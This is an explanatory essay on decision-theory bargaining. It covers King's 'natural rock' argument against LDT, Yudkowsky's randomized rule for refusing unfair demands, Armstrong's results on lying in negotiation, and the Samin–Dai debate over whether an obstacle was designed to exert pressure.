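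The cases also differ in whether X could have avoided the loss. An X that refuses a natural rock's dollar could have taken it. An X that gets $5 from its own copy could not have got $9 without being a different agent, because if it had demanded $9 for certain, its copy would have done the same and both would have got nothing.

### Why nobody can profit by becoming the rock

A player who reads the argument might rewrite himself into a program that always demands $9, or build a robot to demand it for him. King explains that neither will work, because the LDT agent will refuse to give in. In King's words, "Only a truly natural $9 rock can win." The LDT agent's policy has no effect on whether it meets a natural rock, but giving in to people who have made themselves into rocks would encourage more people to do the same.

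King takes the epigraph of his post from Yudkowsky's page on the ultimatum game, which makes the same distinction. Yudkowsky considers a robot whose code rejects every offer below $9. He thinks a Proposer should offer the $9 only some of the time if someone designed the robot, since otherwise any agent that can modify itself could become such a robot and collect the money. But he says a farmer should not turn down the "offer" of a field that yields an "unfair" amount of grain.

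The argument targets an intuition that, according to King, people had about LDT: an LDT agent would never regret its decision theory, because if a better one existed, the agent would just copy it. On this view, an LDT agent acts as though it could rewrite itself, so its environment can never punish it for being an LDT agent. In King's problem, a second LDT agent can punish it. The second agent can refuse a player who imitates a rock, commits in advance to demanding $9, or literally rewrites himself into a rock, because it knows that he did not have to. King concludes that the first LDT agent "will literally regret not being hardcoded".

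This regret differs from a CDT agent's in Parfit's hitchhiker problem. The CDT agent would gain by turning itself into an agent that pays, because the driver cares only whether it will pay. In King's problem, the LDT opponent also cares why the player demands $9, and a player who changes himself in order to get $9 gives the opponent a reason to refuse. The LDT agent can therefore wish it had always been a rock, but it wouldn't gain by turning itself into one.

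A commenter on King's post imagines people deciding whether to build an AI as an LDT agent or as a rock that demands $9. If they chose the rock because it does better in this game, it would no longer be a natural rock, and the commenter expects it would average slightly less than $5. If so, LDT does no worse in this game than the other agents they could have chosen. King's argument still shows that a natural rock gets more, but it gives the builders no reason to build a $9 rock.

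The argument has more practical force against an agent that considers only its opponent's demand. A CDT agent that knows its opponent is certain to demand $9 will demand $1, whether the opponent is a natural rock or a man who rewrote himself to make that demand. Anyone able to rewrite himself this way would get $9 against such an agent, so he has a reason to do it.

### Comparing two players in the same seat

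One commenter dislikes what looks like a requirement that a rational agent do at least as well as its *opponent*. The commenter argues that it should instead do at least as well as any other agent would in its place, and that a $9 rock in the LDT agent's place would get $0 against another $9 rock.

As King replies, the first case of his proof compares how the rock and another X each do against the same opponent, X, and the rock gets more. This is the test the commenter asks for. The complaint would be fair if King had instead set an LDT agent against a rock and declared the rock the winner by $9 to $1, because the LDT agent does as well as anyone could in that match. King accepts that the $9 rock gets $0 in the second case, but the agent that outperforms X there is the $1 rock.

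A less obvious problem is that the argument uses what X demands from a natural rock to infer what it would demand from a rock in that seat. This inference is valid only if X treats the rock in the seat as natural too. Suppose someone runs a tournament in which players take turns against an LDT agent, and he enters a $9 rock because he has read King's post and expects it to do well. If the LDT agent knows this, it faces a designed rock. If it always refuses designed rocks, the results in the first column of the table become at most $5 for the LDT player, $0 for the $9 rock and $1 for the $1 rock.

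The proof works against LDT only if the rock ended up in the seat for a reason unconnected with how the LDT agent would respond, such as having rolled there. That situation is coherent, and King has it in mind when he says that only a natural rock can win, but it makes the comparison unusual. An LDT player who demanded $9 for certain would get nothing from its copy, while the rock makes the same demand and gets $9, because the opponent responds to where the demand came from. For this reason, one commenter says that the problem is not fair in the technical sense. King answers that anyone who follows a decision theory can reasonably expect to play against others who follow it.

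### What it means to know the opponent

Another objection in the comments is that doing better in a given case does not make an agent more rational. One might as well call it rational to buy a particular lottery ticket because it is the winning one. King replies that he is assuming the LDT agent knows what the game is and who its opponent is. A critic denies that he is really assuming this, and offers a choice between two descriptions of the case:

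- The opponent really is a rock. Then it gains nothing by "winning", and it makes no sense to call an agent more or less rational than something without preferences.
- The opponent is whoever wrote the number on the rock and put it in front of the agent. Then the game began earlier, with a person trying to manipulate the LDT agent into doing badly, and the example fails.

If somebody inscribed the rock, the critic is right that the $9 demand is only the last stage of a longer game. The right model is then the designer program, in which the LDT agent does best to refuse the rock. But King himself says that the LDT agent refuses designed rocks. This half of the critic's reply shows that nobody can use the rock to exploit a well-informed LDT agent, but it does not affect King's claim about natural rocks.

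The LDT agent also has to know more about its opponent than the demand or even the complete code. A natural rock and a man who has rewritten himself to demand $9 could both be running the program "return 9", and the agent could not tell from the code which of the two it was facing. It would have to know how the opponent came to run that program, and whether this had anything to do with the agent's own policy. Another comment on the post asserts that if some agent had sent the rock, the player "would know that fact". A thought experiment can stipulate this, but a real bargainer would often have to guess.

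The general proof doesn't assume that the agent knows what kind of opponent it faces. An agent that can't tell its opponents apart and always demands $5 gets nothing against a $9 rock, so it falls under the second case. The argument about LDT does depend on this knowledge, because the LDT agent is supposed to give in to a natural rock, refuse a designed one, and do something else against another LDT agent.

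If nobody inscribed the rock, the critic's point about preferences rules out King's description of the "$9 rock" as "more rational than LDT in this problem", because a stone has no aims that it could pursue well or badly. The rock's $9 in the table is the amount that a fixed demand of $9 would bring in.

This does not undermine the second case of the proof, because an X that refuses the dollar left by a natural rock that demands $9 does badly by its own preferences. Something other than a rock can also do better than X, since a CDT agent that knew it was facing such a rock would take the dollar.

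In the first case, one can replace the rock with someone who has preferences, such as a man who likes money as much as anyone but demands nine-tenths of everything because of a habit he picked up by accident as a child. He has never thought about how others would respond, and nobody taught him the habit in the hope that it would make money. An LDT agent that knew all this would treat his demand as fixed and ask for $1, so he would get $9.

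Neither of the critic's two descriptions fits a man who demands $9 out of habit, since he has preferences and nobody set his demand for him. He gets more than an LDT agent would in his place, which is all that King's definition of rationality requires. The lottery comparison fits him better, because he did not reason his way to the $9. A player who adopted the habit to get $9 from an LDT agent would be turning himself into a designed rock.

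## Refusing often enough that an unfair demand does not pay

An agent that always settles for $1 gives people a reason to demand $9. If it never settles for less than $5, it gets nothing whenever the other side insists on more than $5. Yudkowsky suggests accepting an unfair division some of the time, but not so often that the proposer can expect to gain more from it than from a fair one. The commenter who told King that an LDT agent could make unfair demands unprofitable was relying on this rule.

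### Deriving the acceptance rate

Suppose the Responder in an ultimatum game regards $5 each as the fair split, and the Proposer offers a split that lets her keep *d* dollars, where *d* is more than 5. If the Responder accepts with probability *p*, the Proposer expects *p* × *d* dollars. An even split would have given her $5 for certain, so the unfair offer earns her less on average whenever *p* is less than 5/*d*.

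Within that limit, the Responder wants *p* to be as high as possible, because he gets 10 − *d* dollars each time he accepts. So he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/*d*. He always accepts an offer of $5 or more.

Yudkowsky's page on the ultimatum game gives a formula that stays just under the limit. If the offer is *q* dollars, the Responder accepts with probability

```
p = ( 5 / (10 − q) ) ^ 1.01
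```

The Responder accepts an offer of $4 with a probability of about 83%. The Proposer then expects 0.83 × $6 = $4.98, and the Responder expects 0.83 × $4 = $3.32. The Responder accepts an offer of $1 with a probability of 55%, just under 5/9, so the Proposer expects $4.95. She loses a few cents by asking for more than $5, and the loss grows slightly as she asks for more.

In the demand game, an agent that foresees a demand for $9 can get the same effect by demanding $1 just under 5/9 of the time and $5 otherwise. A Proposer can protect herself in a similar way from a Responder who holds out for $9. She can offer $5, or offer $9 half the time and $1 the other half. With the mixed offer, he averages $4.50 if he refuses the $1.

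The table compares the rule with two simpler ones. Each cell gives the chance that the Responder accepts, then the expected payoffs of the Proposer and the Responder.

| Offer | Refuse anything under $5 | Accept in proportion to the offer | Accept slightly less than 5/*d* of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100%: $5.00, $5.00 | 50%: $2.50, $2.50 | 100%: $5.00, $5.00 |
| $4 | 0%: $0, $0 | 40%: $2.40, $1.60 | 83%: $4.98, $3.32 |
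| $3 | 0%: $0, $0 | 30%: $2.10, $0.90 | 71%: $4.97, $2.13 |
| $2 | 0%: $0, $0 | 20%: $1.60, $0.40 | 62%: $4.96, $1.24 |
| $1 | 0%: $0, $0 | 10%: $0.90, $0.10 | 55%: $4.95, $0.55 |

Under all three rules, the Proposer does best by offering $5. Flat refusal costs nothing if both sides agree exactly on what is fair, but if the Proposer honestly thinks the Responder's fair share is $4.99 and offers that, both get nothing. Accepting with a probability proportional to the offer keeps a one-cent disagreement from ruining every deal, but the Responder then turns down half of all even splits.

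A penalty of a few cents may be too small to deter unfair offers if some Responders accept them more often than others. Yudkowsky imagines that most Responders accept an offer of $3 with probability 70%, which makes it worth $4.90 on average to the Proposer, while a few "doves" accept it with probability 90%, which makes it worth $6.30. If she can't tell them apart and more than one Responder in 14 is a dove, she does better by offering $3 than by offering $5. If the others accept with probability 71%, as in the table, about one dove in 44 Responders is enough. The other Responders would have to refuse more often to make up for the doves.

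People refuse more often than the rule requires. In one experiment Yudkowsky cites, Responders accepted 79% of $4 offers, 45% of $3 offers and 20% of $1 offers, so the Proposer could expect $4.74, $3.15 and $1.80 on average. He thinks this harshness may make sense when some players are doves. People are also much more willing to accept $2 if they know the experimenter barred the Proposer from offering more, which suggests they are responding to her choice and not just to the unequal result. Ordinary resentment of a stingy Proposer would also explain this, and the subjects could not read each other's policies as the theory's LDT agents can.

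### The rule in Chicken

In 2024 a supporter of the rule extended it to threats in other games, using a version of Chicken with a much worse crash than Schwarz's:

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 5 |
| **Agent goes straight** | 5, −1 | −100, −100 |

The drivers could toss a coin to decide who goes straight. Each would then expect (5 − 1)/2 = 2, which serves as the fair value. Suppose that the other driver instead commits himself to going straight. If the agent swerves with probability *p*, he expects

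5*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 105*p* − 100.

This is less than 2 if *p* is below 102/105, or about 97.1%. So the agent swerves 97% of the time. The other driver's expected payoff is then 1.85, a little less than he would have got from the coin.

The agent itself expects −3.97, which is far better than the −100 it would get by never swerving but worse than the −1 it would get by always swerving. It accepts an extra loss of almost 3 so that other drivers don't benefit from making commitments like this one. The loss is wasted if the other driver would have made the commitment whatever the agent's policy was, or if the obstacle is a boulder that nobody put in the road.

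The calculation works for other threats too. Let *f* be what the threatener would get from a fair settlement, *g* what he gets if the agent gives in, and *c* what he loses if it refuses. The agent can give in with any probability below (*f* + *c*)/(*g* + *c*) and still leave him worse off than with a fair settlement. In the ultimatum game, the Proposer loses nothing beyond the deal when refused, so *c* is zero and the limit is 5/*d* again. The more a refusal would hurt the threatener, the more often the agent can give in without making the threat worthwhile.

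### Where the idea came from

The rule wastes money by design. When the Responder refuses 17% of $4 offers, the two players lose an average of $1.70 of their $10. Yudkowsky accepted some waste because of a proof in Armstrong's *In the Pareto world liars prosper*. An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Armstrong considers any procedure that takes two players' stated utilities, always picks a Pareto-optimal outcome or a lottery over outcomes, and treats the players alike when their statements are symmetrical. In the pairs below, X's utility comes first.

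1. Suppose the options are (0, 1), (1, 0), (0.95, 0.95), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.55, 0.55). The procedure must pick (0.95, 0.95).
2. Y now claims that this option is worth only 0.4 to him, so that it looks like (0.95, 0.4). If the procedure responds with a lottery that gives some weight to (0, 1), Y really gets more than 0.95 and his lie has paid. To prevent this, it must pick (0.95, 0.4), (1, 0) or a lottery between them.
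3. Now suppose instead that the true options are (0, 1), (1, 0), (0.55, 0.55), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4). If both players are honest, each gets 0.55.
4. X claims that (0.4, 0.6) is worth 0.6 to her and that (0.6, 0.4) is worth 0.95. The stated utilities are now exactly the same as after Y's lie, so the procedure must respond in the same way. X really gets at least 0.6, and her lie has paid.

So at least one of the two players can gain by lying. Neither can if they toss a coin and let the winner choose the outcome, but that procedure is not always Pareto-optimal.

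In *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, Armstrong (2013) found that under the standard bargaining solutions, a liar who knows everyone's preferences can obtain any single outcome that both sides prefer to no deal, by claiming that every other outcome is worse for him than no deal. If both sides lie like this, they usually end up with no deal. A follow-up, *Lying in negotiations*, adds that giving up Pareto-optimality does not by itself protect an honest player.

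Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013) applies the idea to disagreements about fairness. Its example is a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that can read each other's code. If both cooperate throughout, each earns 12, and if both defect throughout, each earns 8. Suppose the opponent will cooperate in three rounds only if the agent cooperates in all four, which gives the agent 9 and the opponent 14. The agent would earn more by accepting than by defecting throughout, but then every opponent that could read its code would demand the same terms.

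An agent that considers 12 each fair can still safely accept 10 for itself and 11 for the opponent, because the opponent also gets less than he would under the fair bargain. Yudkowsky proposes that each side list a series of bargains, starting with the one it considers fair. Each later bargain is worse for both sides, especially the side making the list. Unless their ideas of fairness are very far apart, the two lists should meet at a bargain that is better than no agreement.

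In the comments, Armstrong suggested a less wasteful version in which each player receives what the other considers fair for him. If one player thinks $5 each is fair and the other thinks he deserves $6, the first gets $4, the second gets $5, and $1 is wasted. A commenter pointed out that what a player allots to the other doesn't affect his own payoff, so he could threaten to allot less without losing anything. Even a tiny penalty for unfairness prevents this. For a similar reason, the Responder accepts *slightly* less than 5/*d* of the time. At exactly 5/*d*, the Proposer would expect $5 from any offer between $1 and $5 and would have no reason to prefer the fair one.

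The 2013 proposal doesn't involve randomness, which limits its use in the ultimatum game. The players either share the full $10 or get nothing, so no single outcome leaves both slightly worse off than an even split. If the Responder refuses at random, however, both can be slightly worse off on average. Yudkowsky's ultimatum page, last updated in 2016, describes this randomized version, and he later put it into a novel, where children learn it by dividing 12 sweets.

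*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) gives a general mathematical version of the non-random proposal. Each player specifies a set of outcomes in which he does not feel exploited, and the procedure picks an outcome that is Pareto-optimal within the overlap. In one example, full cooperation would give two players 1 each, but each thinks he should get 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each accepts less than 1.1 only if the other's payoff also falls, by a tenth as much. They end up with about 0.77 each. The post proves that the sets overlap if they meet certain conditions, but it takes each player's idea of exploitation as given.

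### Unknown payoffs

To apply the rule, the agent needs to know what the other side stands to gain and lose. The driver in Chicken stood to lose 100 in a crash. If he would lose only 1, the agent should swerve less than half the time. If the agent wrongly assumes he would lose 100 and swerves 97% of the time, he gets about 4.8 on average, more than the 2 he would get from the coin toss.

The 2024 extension advises an agent that knows nothing about the other side's payoffs to refuse every threat. An agent with partial information should give in only at a rate it is sure will not encourage threats. This is safe as a deterrent, but the agent can lose a lot when deterrence fails. In Chicken, an agent that always refuses gets −100 against a driver who really won't swerve.

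The agent must also distinguish a threat from a plan that the other side would carry out anyway. A bank repossesses a house after missed payments to get its money back, and would do so even if it had no hope of influencing anyone. A borrower who refuses to pay, on the principle that one shouldn't reward threats, just loses the house.

The rule removes the incentive to exaggerate one's fair share, but an opponent can still profit by lying about what the deal is worth to him, which is what Armstrong's proof was about. Yudkowsky uses the example of a car that is worth $5,000 to its only seller and $8,000 to its only buyer. An even split of the gain would put the price at $6,500. If the buyer persuades the seller that the car is worth only $6,000 to him, a price of $5,500 looks fair. The seller accepts it every time, and the buyer gains $2,500 instead of $1,500.

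### Offers after a refusal

The derivation assumes that a refusal ends the game. Suppose instead that the Proposer can make a second offer, and that she first demands $9 of the $10. The Responder accepts half the time. When he refuses, she offers an even split, which he accepts. She expects 0.5 × $9 + 0.5 × $5 = $7, and he expects $3.

Accepting the first offer less often does not solve this. If he accepts it with probability *a*, she expects 9*a* + 5(1 − *a*) = 5 + 4*a* dollars, which is more than $5 unless *a* is zero. Refusing at random deters her only if she loses something when he refuses.

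Supporters of the rule reply that the Responder should reject every opening offer from a Proposer who is likely to come back with a better one. He can explain his policy, bargain until she reaches her best offer, and only then decide at random whether to accept, with no further offers allowed. But people sometimes have honest reasons for coming back. The Proposer may have tried to sell elsewhere and done worse than she expected, or either side may have learned something about the value of the goods. A Responder who never reopens talks misses these deals, and if he does reopen them, he often can't tell whether the new offer is a tactic. The critic who raised this knew of no policy that solves both problems.

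The Proposer also has to believe that the Responder will really refuse. Once she has offered $4, he gets $4 by accepting and an average of only $3.32 by following the rule, so a Responder who is not updateless has a reason to break the rule and accept. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an attempt to use the rule at work. Its author, who ran a risk analytics team, told the boss in advance that the chance of staying with the company would be 100% after the top performance rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one and 50% after being put on an improvement plan. The rating was average, and the author rolled a ten-sided die where the boss could not see it, got a 6 and stayed.

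### Disagreement about the fair share

If the two sides' ideas of fairness are close, they lose little. A Proposer who sincerely believes she deserves $6 gets a deal 83% of the time from a Responder who believes in equal shares. If she sincerely believes she deserves $9, nearly half of her offers fail. One critic expects large disagreements to be common in complicated real bargains, and asks whether an agent should revise its idea of fairness after many refusals. If it does, others can refuse on purpose to shift its idea of fairness, but if it doesn't, deals will keep failing. The reply is that people who share a culture may reasonably converge, but an agent dealing with strangers should not let them talk it into an unequal split.

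Agreeing to a procedure for handling disagreement can also leave an agent worse off. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) describes two hypothetical AIs, Friendly and Clippy, that could use Yudkowsky's 2013 procedure. In this example, Clippy expects Friendly to back down if they don't use it. If Clippy agrees to it, Friendly no longer has to fear a ruinous conflict and may demand more, so Clippy declines. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but it would then have to prove what it would have demanded without the procedure.

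The derivation does not require the fair share to be $5. Suppose a Responder considers $8 his due and accepts lower offers with a probability slightly below 2/*d*. A Proposer who knows this does best by offering $8, for the same reason that she offered $5 before. A Proposer who believes in equal shares can respond by offering $8 with a probability slightly below 5/8, so that the Responder expects less than $5, but she too is relying on her own idea of what is fair.

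Even the claim that the Responder is resisting a threat depends on what share is fair. Game theorists commonly define a threat as an announcement that one will respond to some action in a way that harms both sides. A Responder who announces that he will refuse a $4 offer 17% of the time is making a threat in this sense. His supporters say he is doing something different because he asks only for his fair share, but the Responder who wants $8 would say the same.

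Yudkowsky suggests $5 because it is each player's *Shapley value*, a standard measure that divides joint gains according to what each player adds on average. Neither player can earn anything without the other, so they get equal shares. He thinks players could naturally settle on such a division, since nobody gains by claiming more than others think he deserves. But he suggests the rule informally and does not derive it from LDT.

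The rule is meant for an opponent who might hold out in the same way, so LDT does not recommend it against every strategic opponent either. Against a CDT Proposer who foresees its policy, an LDT Responder does better by holding out for $9. The derivation shows only that if $5 is the fair share, refusal is final and the Proposer can predict the Responder's policy, then the Responder must accept an unfair demand for *d* dollars less than 5/*d* of the time to make it unprofitable.

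## Whether the rock was put there by someone

When an agent faces a demand for $9 and accepts the remaining $1 just under 5/9 of the time, it loses about 44 cents on average compared with always accepting. It recovers any of that only if its refusals affect how often people make that demand. So the agent needs to know why the demand is there before it can tell whether refusing is worth the money.

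Yudkowsky advises a farmer to harvest even a field with an "unfair" yield, but he advises a Proposer to offer $9 at most 55% of the time to a robot that rejects anything less. Neither the field nor the robot changes its behaviour during play. His advice differs because somebody designed the robot beforehand to reject lower offers.

### The stone marked "Threat"

Mikhail Samin, who extended the acceptance rule to Chicken in 2024, at first gave stricter advice. He wrote that if the other player is a stone with "Threat" written on it, the agent should treat it just like a person who makes the same threat, even if the stone's behaviour does not seem to depend on the agent's response. He reasoned that people will throw fewer stones at an agent that responds to actions regardless of what produces them.

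This policy has an advantage over one that makes exceptions for natural rocks, because the agent doesn't have to find out whether its opponent rewrote himself to get $9. It treats every $9 demand alike, and an opponent who did rewrite himself still gets less than $5 on average.

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, raised the main objection. In *All of Wei Dai's Comments + Replies*, he points out that an agent cannot apply the acceptance rule without knowing what the other side stands to gain and lose. Samin had told agents that know nothing about these payoffs to refuse every threat. Under that advice, someone who sees only a stone should refuse, since he presumably knows nothing about its payoffs. But a driver should swerve for a boulder rolling towards him, or for a charging animal that is not intelligent enough to work out how he will react.

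If agents give way to boulders and animals, others have an incentive to look like boulders or animals, and to never use LDT or never model anyone else in detail. Dai considers this puzzle unsolved. He also asked whether Samin could state a version of LDT precisely enough to derive the outcomes Samin recommends. Thomas Kwa replied that he recalled Yudkowsky calling this an open problem at a party. Christopher King referred Dai to his own proof that every agent does worse than some other agent at something.

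Samin replied that by a stone he meant a player with fixed behaviour in a game whose payoffs the agent knows. This resolves the problem of the missing payoffs. He said that FDT and UDT agents swerve to avoid a boulder to the extent that swerving doesn't affect how many boulders come their way, and hold their course to the extent that swerving brings more. He doubted that they would regard an ordinary boulder as a threat.

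In a later addition to this reply, Samin distinguished boulders by their origin. LDT agents may swerve for a boulder that rolled down the hill through simple physics. They don't swerve for one that somebody created to influence them, or for a person who turned himself into a boulder because he expected agents to swerve.

This is much more plausible than treating all stones alike, but it gives up the advantage of the original advice, because the agent now has to find out where the boulder came from. Samin suggests that an agent unsure why an animal is charging may have other options, such as tranquillising it, but neither player in the demand game has such an option.

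Samin's reply also contains two different tests. The first is whether swerving brings more boulders, and the second is whether somebody made the boulder in order to influence agents. They give the same answer for a boulder that simply fell, and for a blackmailer who studies his victim before deciding whether to make a threat. They differ on a man who rolls boulders at people in the hope of profit and would keep doing so however they responded. A driver should swerve for this man's boulders under the first test but not under the second.

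### An agent that cannot tell rocks apart

Neither Samin nor Dai works out how common responsive opponents would have to be for refusal to be worthwhile. The calculation below is short, and its figures are not theirs.

Suppose the agent cannot tell one $9 rock from another. A share *s* of its opponents are responsive, and each works out how often the agent would concede to a rock by demanding only $1. He leaves a $9 rock if that would earn him more than $5 on average, and otherwise turns up in person and splits the money evenly. The other opponents are $9 rocks whatever the agent does.

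- If the agent always concedes, every responsive opponent leaves a rock. The agent gets $1 from everyone.
- If it concedes just under 5/9 of the time, a rock would earn a responsive opponent slightly less than $5, so he splits evenly instead. The agent gets $5 from him and about 5/9 of a dollar from each of the rocks. Its average is therefore about (1 − *s*) × 5/9 + *s* × 5.
- If it never concedes, it gets $5 from the responsive opponents and nothing from the rocks, an average of 5*s*.

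No other rate of concession does better than the first two. If the rate is between 5/9 and 1, responsive opponents still leave rocks, and the agent just turns down some of the dollars. If the rate is well below 5/9, the agent turns down more dollars than it needs to.

The second policy beats the first when 5/9 + 40*s*/9 is more than 1, which is when *s* is above 10%.

| Share of responsive opponents | Always concede | Concede just under 5/9 of the time | Never concede |
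|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.00 | $0.56 | $0 |
| 5% | $1.00 | $0.78 | $0.25 |
| 10% | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| 20% | $1.00 | $1.44 | $1.00 |
| 50% | $1.00 | $2.78 | $2.50 |

The break-even share of responsive opponents is 10% because a $9 rock leaves the agent 10% of the money. If the rocks demand $6 instead, the agent can always concede and get $4, or concede just under 5/6 of the time and get about $3.33 from the rocks and $5 from the responsive opponents. The second policy is better only if more than 40% of opponents are responsive. The break-even share is lower for greedier demands because the agent gives up less money each time it refuses one.

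Refusal can lose an agent much more in Samin's version of Chicken, where each driver loses 100 in a crash. An agent that always swerves gets −1 every time, because every responsive driver then commits to going straight. An agent that swerves 97% of the time gets −3.97 on average against a fixed obstacle, but it gets 2 against a responsive driver, who now prefers to toss a coin to decide who goes straight. Swerving 97% of the time beats always swerving only if more than about half of the obstacles and drivers are responsive. Never swerving beats always swerving only if more than 97% of them are.

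On these figures, Dai's boulder is an easy case. Hardly any boulders on a mountain road are there because drivers swerve, so a driver should swerve.

### Makers who do not look

The share *s* counts the opponents who would have acted differently if the agent's policy had been different. It does not count rocks that have makers. Suppose that people made every rock in the population hoping to collect $9, but that none of them ever learns anything about how the agent responds. Then *s* is zero and the agent does best to concede every time. If it refuses because somebody hoped to exploit it, it loses a dollar and has no effect on any of the makers. (If makers copy whatever worked for earlier makers, the agent's refusals may have an effect in the long run.)

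So of Samin's two tests, an agent that wants money should use the one about whether swerving brings more boulders. Whether someone designed the obstacle is only evidence about that. A man who carved "$9" on a stone probably thought about how people would react to it, whereas nobody planned a landslide. But if a designer never looks at anyone's policy, the agent should treat the obstacle as it would a landslide.

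Samin disagrees in at least one kind of case, where someone has turned himself into a boulder. He says it doesn't matter whether that person had tried to predict LDT agents in particular or had only believed that agents in general would swerve. This is too strong, because someone who relies on how agents generally act responds to an LDT agent's policy only if enough agents share it.

Suppose a fraction *r* of the people who might find a $9 rock are LDT agents who all follow the same policy, and everyone else always concedes. If the LDT agents never concede, the rock earns 9 × (1 − *r*) dollars on average, which is more than $5 when *r* is below 4/9, or about 44%. In that case the LDT agents can't make placing the rock unprofitable, and they would do best to take the dollar. If 80% of the finders are LDT agents, they can make it unprofitable, but they have to concede less than 4/9 of the time,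 rather than less than 5/9, to make up for the people who always concede.

Another commenter on Samin's post raised the case of a negotiator who sends a subordinate with no authority to discuss terms. Customer service staff often work like this, since their main task is to send complaining customers away with nothing and never pass the call to a superior. The clerk is a rock, because nothing the customer says will change the offer. But the company that wrote the clerk's instructions may well respond to what customers do, and it presumably considered how they usually react. Whether one customer has reason to hold out depends on how many others would hold out for the same reason.

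A third commenter denied that any of this posed a problem for LDT. Like King's critic, this commenter treated whoever stands to benefit from the rock as the real opponent, and treated uncertainty about whether such a person exists as part of the game. This identifies the right opponent to model. But someone who benefits from the agent's concession may not have considered it when he acted, so finding a person who benefits is not enough to justify refusing.

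### When a rock turns up anyway

Suppose 20% of opponents are responsive, so that the best policy is to concede just under 5/9 of the time. The agent adopts this policy and then meets a $9 rock. What should it conclude?

All the responsive opponents have foreseen the policy and left no rocks, so this rock would have been there whatever the agent did. If the agent concedes, it gets $1. If it follows its policy, it gets about 56 cents on average, and each time it refuses, it gives up a dollar without deterring anyone. An agent that revises its beliefs when it sees the rock, and then picks the best act given those beliefs, will concede.

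But if the agent concedes whenever it meets a rock, the responsive opponents will foresee this and leave rocks. The agent will then get $1 from everyone instead of an average of $1.44. The policy of not conceding works only because the agent would follow it in the situations where following it does no good.

This is easier to accept if the agent meets many opponents. Out of 100, it gets $5 from each of the 20 responsive ones and about $44 in total from the 80 rocks. That makes about $144, compared with $100 for an agent that always concedes. Each refusal still costs the agent a dollar, but the extra money it actually receives from the responsive opponents more than makes up for this.

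The policy is harder to defend when the agent meets only one opponent. If that opponent is a rock, nobody ever gives the agent the $5. The policy would have earned $5 against a responsive opponent, but the agent now knows it isn't facing one. Many people balk for the same reason at a problem called Bomb, in which following the policy that looked best in advance means taking a box that visibly contains a bomb.

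Dai says it seems very puzzling for an agent to want to bind its later self if the agent cares only about the real world and is sure there is only one. The later self knows more about which world is real, so Dai finds it strange for a decision theory to have the earlier self overrule it. Anthony DiGiovanni replies that he sees nothing strange in this, because the two selves have different incentives when they know different things, as in Parfit's hitchhiker problem.

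DiGiovanni says he cares only about the real world and sees no independent reason for his choices at different times to be consistent. On that view, someone who has met a rock should take the dollar, even if an hour earlier he would have paid to become a person who refuses. A defender of the policy has to say that it is still right to act on a plan after learning that it benefited nobody. Dai himself no longer fully endorses UDT, although he still prefers it to every other specific approach he knows. He says that if his future self follows something like UDT, it will be because that self thinks it right, not because an earlier self committed to it.

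### What it is worth to tell the rocks apart

The agent refuses rocks that would have been there anyway only because it cannot tell them from rocks that responsive opponents left. If it could always recognise them, and responsive opponents knew this, it could concede to all those rocks and refuse any that a responsive opponent left. Responsive opponents would then leave none. The agent would get $1 from each rock and $5 from everyone else, an average of 1 + 4*s* dollars.

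When the responsive share is 10%, the agent gets $1.40 instead of $1.00, and this gain of 40 cents is the largest possible. At 50%, it gets $3.00 instead of $2.78. If nobody is responsive, it gains nothing, because it should concede to every rock anyway.

Even a test that misses half of the rocks left by responsive opponents is good enough to deter those opponents from leaving them. Suppose the agent refuses every rock that its test identifies as the work of a responsive opponent, and concedes to all the others. If the test catches a share *h* of such rocks, leaving one earns 9 × (1 − *h*) dollars on average, which is less than $5 when *h* is above 4/9.

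False alarms matter more. Suppose the test catches half of the rocks left by responsive opponents but wrongly flags 10% of other rocks. If 20% of opponents are responsive, the agent averages 0.8 × 0.9 × $1 + 0.2 × $5 = $1.72, compared with $1.44 if it refuses at random. Random refusal is equivalent to using a worthless test that flags just over 4/9 of all rocks regardless of who left them. Any test that does better than chance therefore improves on random refusal, provided the agent adjusts how often it refuses.

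Responsive opponents will try to defeat the test by making their rocks look natural. Dai worried about this incentive to look like a stone, and how serious it is depends on what a disguise costs. If a disguise costs *k* dollars and the agent concedes to natural-looking rocks with probability *c*, a responsive opponent who uses one earns 9*c* − *k*. The agent can keep this below $5 by setting *c* just under (5 + *k*)/9. With a $2 disguise, it can concede almost 7/9 of the time. If a convincing disguise costs more than $4, it can safely concede to every rock that looks natural.

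The easiest way to disguise a threat is usually with words. One critic of the policy of refusing threats considers bandits who tell farmers to hand over half their wheat or die. If the bandits would really prefer to kill the farmers and take everything, they are in the same position as the bank that repossesses a house, and the farmers should hand over the wheat. So every group of bandits should act as though it would be happy to kill, even if it is bluffing, and the farmers have to guess which kind they face. The critic concludes that the resulting policy is much more complicated than "don't give in to threats".

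The commenter who saw no difficulty for LDT replied to worries like this that any agent can go wrong if others deceive it about the game. That is true, but false information about a rock's origin affects the theories differently. In the demand game, a CDT agent that knows a demand is fixed concedes and gets $1, whatever the demand's origin. An LDT agent that mistakes every designed rock for a natural one does the same, but one that mistakes natural rocks for designed ones refuses dollars that the CDT agent would have taken.

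### Low offers from people and from machines

Experiments on the ultimatum game suggest that people also care about where a low offer came from. Blount (1995), in *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, compared offers that other participants chose with offers that a computer drew at random. Responders accepted unequal offers more often when the computer made them.

An LDT Responder would make the same distinction, since a random draw does not depend on how he would answer. But the result may also arise because Responders regard the computer's random draw as fair, since it gives each player an equal chance of getting the larger amount. In 2005, Gary Bolton, Jordi Brandts and Axel Ockenfels found that people considered a lottery that was fair on average, but left one player with more than the other, about as acceptable as a fair outcome.

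In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) kept the offer the same and changed what else the Proposer could have offered. For example, a Proposer who offers $2 and keeps $8 might have been able to offer an even split, or might have had nothing better to offer. Rejection rates for identical offers differed systematically with the alternatives, which would not happen if Responders cared only about who ends up with how much money. Yudkowsky cites this finding about restricted $2 offers.

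Falk and colleagues conclude that models based only on how the money is divided cannot fully explain why people punish low offers. Models based only on the Proposer's intentions did not fit the data either. People seem to care about both, so some turn down a poor offer even from a Proposer who had no choice. An LDT Responder who wanted only money would always accept such an offer.

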